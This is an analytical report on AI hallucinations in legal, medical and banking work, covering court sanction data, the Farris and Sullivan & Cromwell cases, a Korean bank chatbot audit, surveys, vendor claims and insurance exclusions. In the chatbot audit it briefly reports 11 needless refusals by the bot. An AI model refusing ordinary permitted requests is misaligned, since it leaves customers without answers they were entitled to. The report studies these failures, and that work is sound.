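| May 25, 2025 | 116 | – |
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | 2.0 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The number of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, but the latest figures are probably incomplete, because decisions take time to reach him. He added 729 cases between May 17 and October 10, over 100 more than the quarterly figures imply for that period, so some were probably older decisions. The totals for the third and fourth quarters may rise in the same way. Tools may also be inventing fewer cases while still misreading real ones, which judges are less likely to notice.

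### Who is in the database

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which the court didn't confirm that anyone had used AI, which he calls a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

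Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. In the data Vaquill downloaded on October 12, 2026, 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. A year earlier, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) found almost the same split in US cases, with 160 involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. Worldwide, more than 800 decisions involve lawyers, according to Hicks.

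A case can be in the database without a court having punished anyone. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries for lawyers. In 158 entries, the lawyer had to pay money. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. The other entries include warnings and orders to explain.

The database also gives little help to a firm choosing between a vertical tool and a general-purpose model. Of the 587 entries, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis, so vertical tools do cause errors that reach courts. But nobody can tell from these counts which is riskier without knowing how many lawyers use each product.

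The same problem affects comparisons between firms. Pfefferkorn found that half of the 129 firms and government offices in her sample were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. She also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small firms, so their large share of the sample doesn't show that they are more careless. To show that, she would have needed to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size had filed.

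### Why the count can't become a rate

Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. More use of AI, worse checking, more vigilant judges or a better search by Charlotin could each have caused part of that rise.

The database's 361 cases in 2026 are consistent with very different error rates, even if each case involved one faulty document. If US lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in that time and courts caught every faulty one, the error rate would be 0.04%. If they filed 100,000 and courts caught one faulty document in ten, it would be 3.6%, a hundred times higher.

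Charlotin himself thinks hallucinations are not a major problem in court. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. The number is surely small as a share of all filings, but most filings may involve no AI at all. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to their administrative office. That would make the count of sanctions more complete, but it would not count AI-assisted filings or errors that nobody caught.

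Counts also vary with what is being counted. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and reported at least 25 cases for 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Bureau's count covers undisclosed AI use as well as false material. In one case, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a police officer told Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could, which was serious misconduct but did not necessarily involve a hallucination.

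### United States v. Farris: real cases, false quotations

Individual decisions show more clearly than the totals how safeguards fail. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), John Farris appealed to the Sixth Circuit after the trial judge increased his sentence for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. One of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

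The judges became suspicious when they saw the name of the file, "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they checked the brief, they found errors in three passages:

| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines | A quotation about people who merely know of a crime | The quotation isn't there |
| United States v. Washington | The court reversed a similar increase in sentence; a supporting quotation | The court upheld the increase; the quotation isn't there |
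| United States v. Anthony | The court removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone; a supporting quotation | The court removed it over a counting method, and the defendant had conceded that he directed others; the quotation isn't there |

In case Howe had simply mixed up his citations, the judges searched for similar wording in other legal sources. They found none.

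The tool's legal database is meant to prevent invented cases, and all three sources are real. But checking that they exist wouldn't have exposed the false quotations or the misstated decisions. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers," citing the Stanford study, which had found similar errors in an earlier Westlaw product.

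That left Howe as the last safeguard. He spent six hours adding to the draft and admitted that he hadn't properly verified it. He could have searched the three sources for the quoted words in a few minutes. Catching the misstated decisions would have taken longer, since he would have had to read both judgments. The court also faulted him for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work instead of doing it himself or having another lawyer do it.

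Howe answered the court's questions promptly and accepted full responsibility. The judges still took him off the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent their opinion to the officials who handle discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

The judges caught the errors themselves, with help from a file name that Howe could easily have changed. They might well have found the errors anyway when they read the cited cases. But a court with less time, or no reason for suspicion, could have missed a false quotation from a real decision.

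### Sullivan & Cromwell: rules, training and a second review

Unlike Howe, who had a small practice and a new tool, Sullivan & Cromwell has more than 900 lawyers and had a formal program for preventing this kind of error. On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted errors in it. On April 18, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to the judge to apologise and admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

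According to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the letter didn't name the tool. It did describe the firm's safeguards, and it's possible to see where each one fell short:

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two compulsory training modules | Keep untrained lawyers away from AI tools | The firm tracked who had finished the course, which can't show whether they later followed it |
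| A written policy on AI use | Make lawyers verify everything | Lawyers preparing the motion didn't follow it |
| A separate review of citations | Catch errors from any source | The review missed the AI's errors and some human ones |

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers, for errors including wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* puts the total at about three dozen. It also reports that the firm described some as clerical errors unrelated to AI, so neither total measures the number of hallucinations. The reviewers missed these ordinary errors too, so the plausibility of AI text probably isn't the only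 reason the review failed. The motion was an emergency, and haste may explain both the skipped policy and the weak review.

The firm rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. It also filed a corrected motion, Carrier Management (2026) reports.

Similar safeguards failed at a firm in Delaware. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a November ruling, Leiske v. Kidd, about a brief with quotations that didn't exist. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the lawyer responsible chaired its AI subcommittee. After learning of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. According to Brinsa, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and didn't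 sanction the firm. The remaining errors were harder to detect, because finding them required reading the cases instead of searching for the quoted words.

In another case, State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that eight court filings contained fake authorities. The lawyer who used the AI mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, according to Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. A vendor could prevent this misunderstanding by marking each citation as checked or unchecked and saying what the check covered.

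### An audit of a Korean financial chatbot

A bank's chatbot usually answers customers without a professional checking its answers first, so its errors reach them uncorrected. Cho and colleagues, who created the K-FinHallu test, also published figures from a financial chatbot in use in Korea, without naming the company that runs it. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors. Financial experts closely examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations.

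To estimate the rate for all 2,265 answers, Cho and colleagues assumed that the other 526 flagged answers contained hallucinations just as often as the 434:

(960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) = 42.4% × 51.6% = 21.9%

That would be about 495 answers, or more than one in five. Cho and colleagues don't explain how the experts picked the 434 answers. If the experts picked them at random, chance alone would probably shift the result by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. If they started with the most suspicious answers, the estimate is too high.

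The calculation also assumes that the 1,305 answers nobody flagged were all free of hallucinations. Assessors who missed even a few plausible falsehoods would make the estimate too low. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Only the 224 confirmed answers were hallucinated | 9.9% |
| The other flagged answers were like the 434, and the unflagged ones were all sound | 21.9% |
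| The same, but 5% of the unflagged answers were hallucinated | 24.8% |
| Every flagged answer that the experts didn't examine was hallucinated, and the unflagged ones were all sound | 33.1% |

Even 9.9% would be a lot for a service that explains loans. However, the experts counted some responses as hallucinations that other researchers wouldn't. Of the 224 hallucinations, 11 were needless refusals and 21 were answers that missed the point of the question. Without those, the estimate falls from 21.9% to 18.8%.

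The other 192 are more worrying. The chatbot made up a detail in 73 of them, and in 65 it answered although the passages it had found didn't contain the answer. Only 22 involved a wrong number, so a bank that checked only the figures in its chatbot's answers would have missed most of the hallucinations.

Some of the flagged answers also relied on outdated documents, an error that doesn't count as hallucination here. If a chatbot correctly repeats last year's repayment fee, its answer matches its source, but the customer is still told the wrong fee. The bank has to fix this by updating its documents, because a program that compares the answer with the source won't catch the error.

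The chatbot did much worse than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the laboratory test from the same paper. In that test, 35 of the two models' 808 answers (4.3%) contradicted the documents, added unsupported details or missed the point. About 14% of the chatbot's answers had these errors, by the same method that gives 21.9%. The comparison is rough because Cho and colleagues chose the passages for the laboratory test themselves, so those models didn't depend on a live search, and another model graded their answers. The chatbot's figures are also reported without the name of its model. Still, a bank that relied on the laboratory result would have expected far fewer false answers than its customers might get.

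### What an audit of AI scribes has to compare

Auditing an AI scribe is more complicated, because a doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record. The auditor needs the recording of the consultation, the scribe's draft and the note that the doctor signed. Comparing the draft with the recording gives the tool's error rate, and comparing the signed note with the recording gives the rate of errors that the doctor missed.

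Suppose a clinic picks 400 consultations at random and finds at least one hallucination in each of 60 drafts. Twelve of the signed notes still contain one. The tool's answer-level rate is 15%, the rate for signed notes is 3%, and the doctors fully corrected 80% of the faulty drafts. With only 12 faulty notes, the true rate in signed notes could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.2%, but the clinic still learns far more from this audit than it could by counting complaints.

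Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, which corresponds to the first comparison. This figure comes from test drafts, so it doesn't measure how many false sentences doctors leave in patients' records. Figures on how often doctors edit drafts don't measure this either, since a doctor may sign a false note unchanged.

Choosing consultations at random matters as much as how many are chosen. If the clinic audits only notes that patients or colleagues have questioned, it gets a list of known failures, much like Charlotin's. And if it deletes each recording once the doctor signs the note, an auditor can't check whether the patient mentioned an inhaler. Clinics have good privacy reasons to delete recordings, but this one could ask a sample of patients for permission to keep theirs until an audit is finished.

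### Why the public cases come from courts

Opposing lawyers get a copy of a court filing, and any mistake they find in it helps their client. They can look up each cited case in the same databases as its author. If they miss an error, the judge or a clerk may still catch it, and the judge can describe it in a public decision. David Howorth of Avvoka, a company that automates legal documents, calls court hallucinations the most obvious kind of AI error because a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't", according to Law Gazette.

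Courts are also giving lawyers more reason to check their opponents' citations. A New York judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Other judges have started to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations. In at least two cases, judges denied fees or relief to lawyers who hadn't pointed out such errors, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) quotes. If lawyers check more, the number of recorded cases could rise even while the tools improve.

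Nobody plays that role in a bank chat, where the customer is often the only person who reads the answer. Someone who asks about a repayment fee probably doesn't know what the fee is. If the customer later discovers an error and complains, the bank can refund the money and correct the chatbot without any public record. The conversations also contain private financial information. Cho and colleagues could publish totals for the Korean chatbot, but not the conversations.

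A clinical note is private too. Often only the doctor and the patient know what they said, and the patient may never read the note. If another doctor relies on an invented examination six months later, any harm may look like the normal course of the disease. A patient who traces the harm to the note can sue, but many such claims settle without a judgment that explains what went wrong.

Errors in lawyers' own work outside court are just as hard to see. Suppose an AI tool misreads a case, and a lawyer relies on that reading in a memo telling a company that it may dismiss an employee. No opponent reads the memo, and if the employee never sues, the error stays in the firm's files. The same error in a court brief could have ended up in Charlotin's database.

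The lack of well-known cases from hospitals and banks is poor evidence that their tools hallucinate less. If the Korean estimate is right, one chatbot gave about 495 hallucinated answers in a single field test, while more than three years of US court decisions had produced 587 entries involving lawyers by October 2026.

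## What practitioners, vendors and insurers say and do

In 2026 surveys, many lawyers, doctors and banks say they worry about AI's accuracy, but they are also using AI much more than before. If they demand near-zero error, that worry should also guide which tools they choose.

### What the surveys found

Companies that sell AI tools ran several of these surveys. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* covers UK lawyers, and Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) covers US physicians, whom the company also serves. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) reports results from Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm with a different interest because it makes its money from human lawyers. The American Medical Association, a doctors' professional body, produced the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative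 Finance, a university research centre, led the work on *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Share using AI | Views on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals, mid-2026 | 94% | 83% are concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output |
| Paragon Legal, in Legal Cheek | More than 250 legal professionals | – | 42% have little or no trust in AI-generated legal work |
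| American Medical Association | 1,692 US physicians, January to February 2026 | 72% | 88% consider it important that a trusted body validates safety and efficacy |
| Doximity | 3,151 US physicians, in two rounds from March 2025 to January 2026 | 63% in the second round | 71% name accuracy and reliability as a barrier or concern |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 financial firms, October 2025 to January 2026 | 81% | 70% name hallucinations and unreliable output as a top risk |

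The figures in the last column depend heavily on how the question was worded. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), only 39% of more than 1,000 legal professionals named inaccurate or fabricated output as their biggest concern. The UK lawyers could evidently name several concerns, since 53% also chose leaks of confidential data and 52% chose relying on AI too much.

Accuracy was the most common concern among Doximity's physicians, in every age group and specialty. It isn't clearly the main concern in finance. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of firms named data privacy, slightly more than named hallucinations. Security and data leakage were the top concern among the community banks in Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026), and KPMG (2026) found that banks considered data privacy the greatest barrier to their AI plans.

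Figures for physicians' use of AI also need careful reading. The American Medical Association's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offers. EMARKETER reported, citing Doximity, that 74% of physicians use AI daily, but that figure covers only physicians who already use AI. Daily users made up about 47% of all respondents in that survey round. Doximity warns that its findings may not apply to physicians in general.

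Vendors also tend to ask survey questions whose answers help them sell. LexisNexis reports that 81% of UK lawyers feel more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, which it offers. It also found that concern about inaccurate output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%. LexisNexis interprets this as doubt about the sources behind the tools, but lawyers may instead be more concerned because they have read about other lawyers being fined.

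### Stated demands and actual use

Lawyers use general-purpose models despite their worries. LawNext (2026) reports that nearly 70% of more than 1,300 legal professionals surveyed by 8am, a legal software company, used generative AI at work in autumn 2025. That was more than double the share a year earlier, and most firms still had no formal AI policy or training. Hicks reports from the same survey that most legal professionals use general-purpose tools at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law firm attorneys who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year.

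Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of professionals use AI that their organisation hasn't approved. The report is based on 1,816 professionals in law, tax, compliance and related fields in 62 countries, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2026).

Practitioners seem to want near-zero error in the finished work, not from the tool itself, and expect to correct the draft. In the Paragon Legal survey, 67% had overridden or corrected AI output, and 58% wouldn't feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. 45% of in-house lawyers consider final contract approval off limits for AI, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*. Physicians are similarly selective. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care,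 but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

The 67% is the share of lawyers who have corrected at least one draft, not an error rate. A lawyer who has corrected one draft in a thousand counts the same as one who corrects every draft, and some of the other 33% may never have checked.

This arrangement also depends on people knowing how to check. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, only 35% of clinicians who knew that their organisation had AI policies knew of any guidelines for validating the accuracy of the output. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, has a product to sell too, but this finding doesn't obviously favour the company.

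Specialised tools are much more popular in medicine. About two-thirds of US physicians use OpenEvidence, according to EMARKETER, perhaps as much because it is free as because it is accurate. EMARKETER also notes that clinicians often use general-purpose and specialised tools for different tasks. In finance, the two kinds of tool overlap. The Cambridge survey found that 76% of firms use OpenAI's models and 63% build internal workflows on models from outside suppliers.

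### The error rate that people say they would accept

Asking whether accuracy matters is easy, and nearly everyone says yes. Very few researchers have asked professionals how many errors they would accept.

At a morning conference in February 2022, radiology staff at a Danish hospital answered an anonymous poll on how often people, and then AI, may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. According to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, the 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. The researchers excluded one outlier, who accepted 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would have raised the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4%.

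The staff were stricter with AI but still accepted an error rate well above zero. The poll was small and informal, and the respondents included secretaries. It also concerned errors of judgment about an X-ray. Someone who accepts that AI will misjudge 7% of worn knees might not accept a single report of an invented fracture.

In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, about 65% of German surgeons wanted an AI screening tool to perform at least as well as a specialist with 10 to 15 years' experience. The surgeons expected even more of tools that support treatment decisions. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with this eye condition cared more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a human or AI made the decision. They hardly minded whether a human or AI did the second check.

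### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

Legal vendors once promised more than they do now. For LLRX, Charlotin, who keeps the database of court cases, compared archived copies of the vendors' web pages with current ones.

| Vendor | Earlier claim | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Casetext (CoCounsel) | CoCounsel "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, says it reduces hallucinations and tells users to verify everything |
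| LexisNexis (Lexis+ AI) | "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", in a 2024 blog title | "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations", at the same web address |
| vLex (Vincent AI) | "Safeguarding against hallucination" | "Trust but verify" |
| CourtAid | "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" | The 2023 post is still online, but later marketing doesn't seem to repeat the claim |
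| Harvey | Charlotin found little sign that it ever promised hallucination-free output | Published its own hallucination benchmark in October 2024 |

Charlotin found that the main vendors had been more careful than he expected, though most still overclaimed. He had thought they promised perfection and then retreated. Thomson Reuters, for instance, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, but in the same piece advised lawyers to check the sources. He looked only at written marketing, and suspects that salespeople and trainers were more optimistic.

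Some lawyers believed the vendors' claims. One told a court that he had relied on LexisNexis's explicit assurance about its citations, and was fined $3,500. Another blamed Eve, a drafting tool whose staff had described its safeguards in training sessions. Eve's website already carried the phrase "Trust but Verify". A vendor that uses this slogan is being more honest, but it leaves the checking to customers who bought the tool to save time.

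Thomson Reuters now sells "Fiduciary-Grade AI". In its *Future of Professionals* report, the company argues that general-purpose tools aren't sufficient for fiduciary work and that "almost right" isn't good enough. It describes the standard in terms of reliable content, security, expertise, verifiable output and human support. That description includes no error rate, so a customer can't easily show that a product fails to meet the standard.

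*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes two signals of reliability that clinical vendors have added to their answers. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade, based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. Doximity's PeerCheck has specialist physicians review some of the AI's answers. An answer that misreports a strong study could still get a high grade from EvidenceGrade. PeerCheck's reviewers could catch the error, but only in the answers they review.

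OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that doctors have the expertise to judge these systems' accuracy. Their expertise probably lets them spot many errors, but less reliably when a source seems to support a wrong answer, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

### What vendors' contracts leave to the customer

Most AI software providers significantly limit their liability when their tools are wrong, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article about banks, puts the limit at 12 months of fees.

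Suppose a law firm pays a vendor $30,000 a year for an AI assistant, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the assistant misstates a clause and this costs a client $2 million, the firm could recover at most $30,000 from the vendor, or 1.5% of the loss.

The firm might then turn to its own insurer, which would normally try to recover any payout from whoever caused the loss. Browne Jacobson warn that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where a contract has limited the insurer's right to do this. By accepting the vendor's standard terms, the firm may therefore have lost its cover for the tool's errors, unless the insurer amends the policy.

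A liability cap means that a vendor's incentive to prevent errors comes mostly from its reputation and the risk of losing customers, and much less from the damage a particular error causes. The cap isn't evidence that the vendor expects many errors, since software companies capped their liability long before they sold language models.

Physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association most often ranked clear liability rules as the most important of seven possible regulatory actions for trusting and adopting AI. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among their top requirements for a tool. Financial firms and their regulators disagree about who should answer for errors. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors.

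### Claims and questions from insurers

EPIC, an insurance broker, surveyed 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest US law firms. Seven reported more AI-related claims over the past year (Bolivar, *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*). The survey's author told Snape that in earlier years insurers had asked firms about AI but hadn't seen claims (*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, 2026).

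The survey counts insurers rather than claims, so an insurer whose AI-related claims rose from one to two counts as much as one whose claims rose from ten to fifty. Some AI-related claims may not involve hallucinations. Conflicts of interest are still the leading cause of malpractice claims. Most of the insurers planned to raise their rates in 2026, but 11 of the 13 also reported materially higher defence costs, so it is unclear how much of the planned increase is due to AI.

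Insurers are asking more questions about AI. An owner of an English law firm told Law Gazette that the firm's insurance renewal form included questions about its AI policies, its risk plans and how staff were using AI. Snape says US insurers often ask similar supplementary questions and want evidence that firms understand the risks and are dealing with them. Browne Jacobson suggest that insurers also ask how a client will validate and monitor its tools. These questions give firms a financial reason to write an AI policy, though lawyers may not follow it, as happened at Sullivan & Cromwell.

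### Exclusions for AI

Many older liability policies don't mention AI, and may therefore cover it by default. Insurers call this silent cover, and some are now ending it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions from Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, and a broader one from the insurer Berkley:

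| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, arising from generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
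| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Liability for using or developing AI, including failure to spot AI content from someone else |

The Verisk exclusions apply to general liability policies, so they probably matter little to a lawyer who misses an AI-invented case. The client's loss is financial, and lawyers insure against that through professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions policies. But Berkley's exclusion does apply to those policies. Under its wording, a lawyer who did not use AI could still lose cover for failing to notice an AI-invented case in another firm's draft.

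The broad wording of the new insurance exclusions is a serious problem when nearly everyone uses AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use may trigger them. If a lawyer used a chatbot only to correct a memo's grammar, and the memo gave bad advice, the insurer and the lawyer's firm might well argue about whether the claim arose from AI.

In July 2026 a Verisk vice president who helped write the company's wording for these exclusions couldn't say how many insurers use them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most types of policy, but she told Insurance Journal that some may charge extra for AI risk instead. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that law firms could be the first to face tighter wording on professional policies. But Snape reports that plenty of insurers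 still want lawyers' business, which has kept that market fairly stable.

Some policies expressly cover AI risks, but insurers more often exclude them, according to the law firm Fenwick. A firm that wants such cover should check whether it includes fines and the cost of redoing work, as well as clients' claims.

### What a premium reveals

A premium reflects what an insurer expects to pay in claims, plus its costs, its profit and a margin for uncertainty. Competition can push it down. Readers cannot work out an AI tool's error rate from the premium because there are too many unknowns.

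Suppose an insurer charges $200 a year per lawyer for AI risk and expects to pay out $120 of it. If the average claim costs $60,000, the insurer expects one claim a year for every 500 lawyers. If each lawyer produces 200 AI-assisted documents a year, that is one claim per 100,000 documents.

Most errors never lead to a claim, because the lawyer catches them, they do no harm or the client never finds out. If 100,000 documents produce one claim, and one error in 1,000 leads to a claim, those documents contained 1,000 errors, a rate of 1%. If one error in 10,000 leads to a claim, the rate was 10%, but the premium is the same because there is still only one claim.

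An exclusion is even weaker evidence of how likely a claim is, because an insurer may refuse a risk whose expected cost is low. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If the firms' errors are unrelated, it will seldom have to pay more than $2 million. But if all the firms use the same tool, one fault could produce 1,000 claims at once. If that happens in one year out of 100, the expected cost is still $1 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $100 million. The insurer could sensibly cover the first group and exclude the second, even though each firm's chance of a claim is the same.
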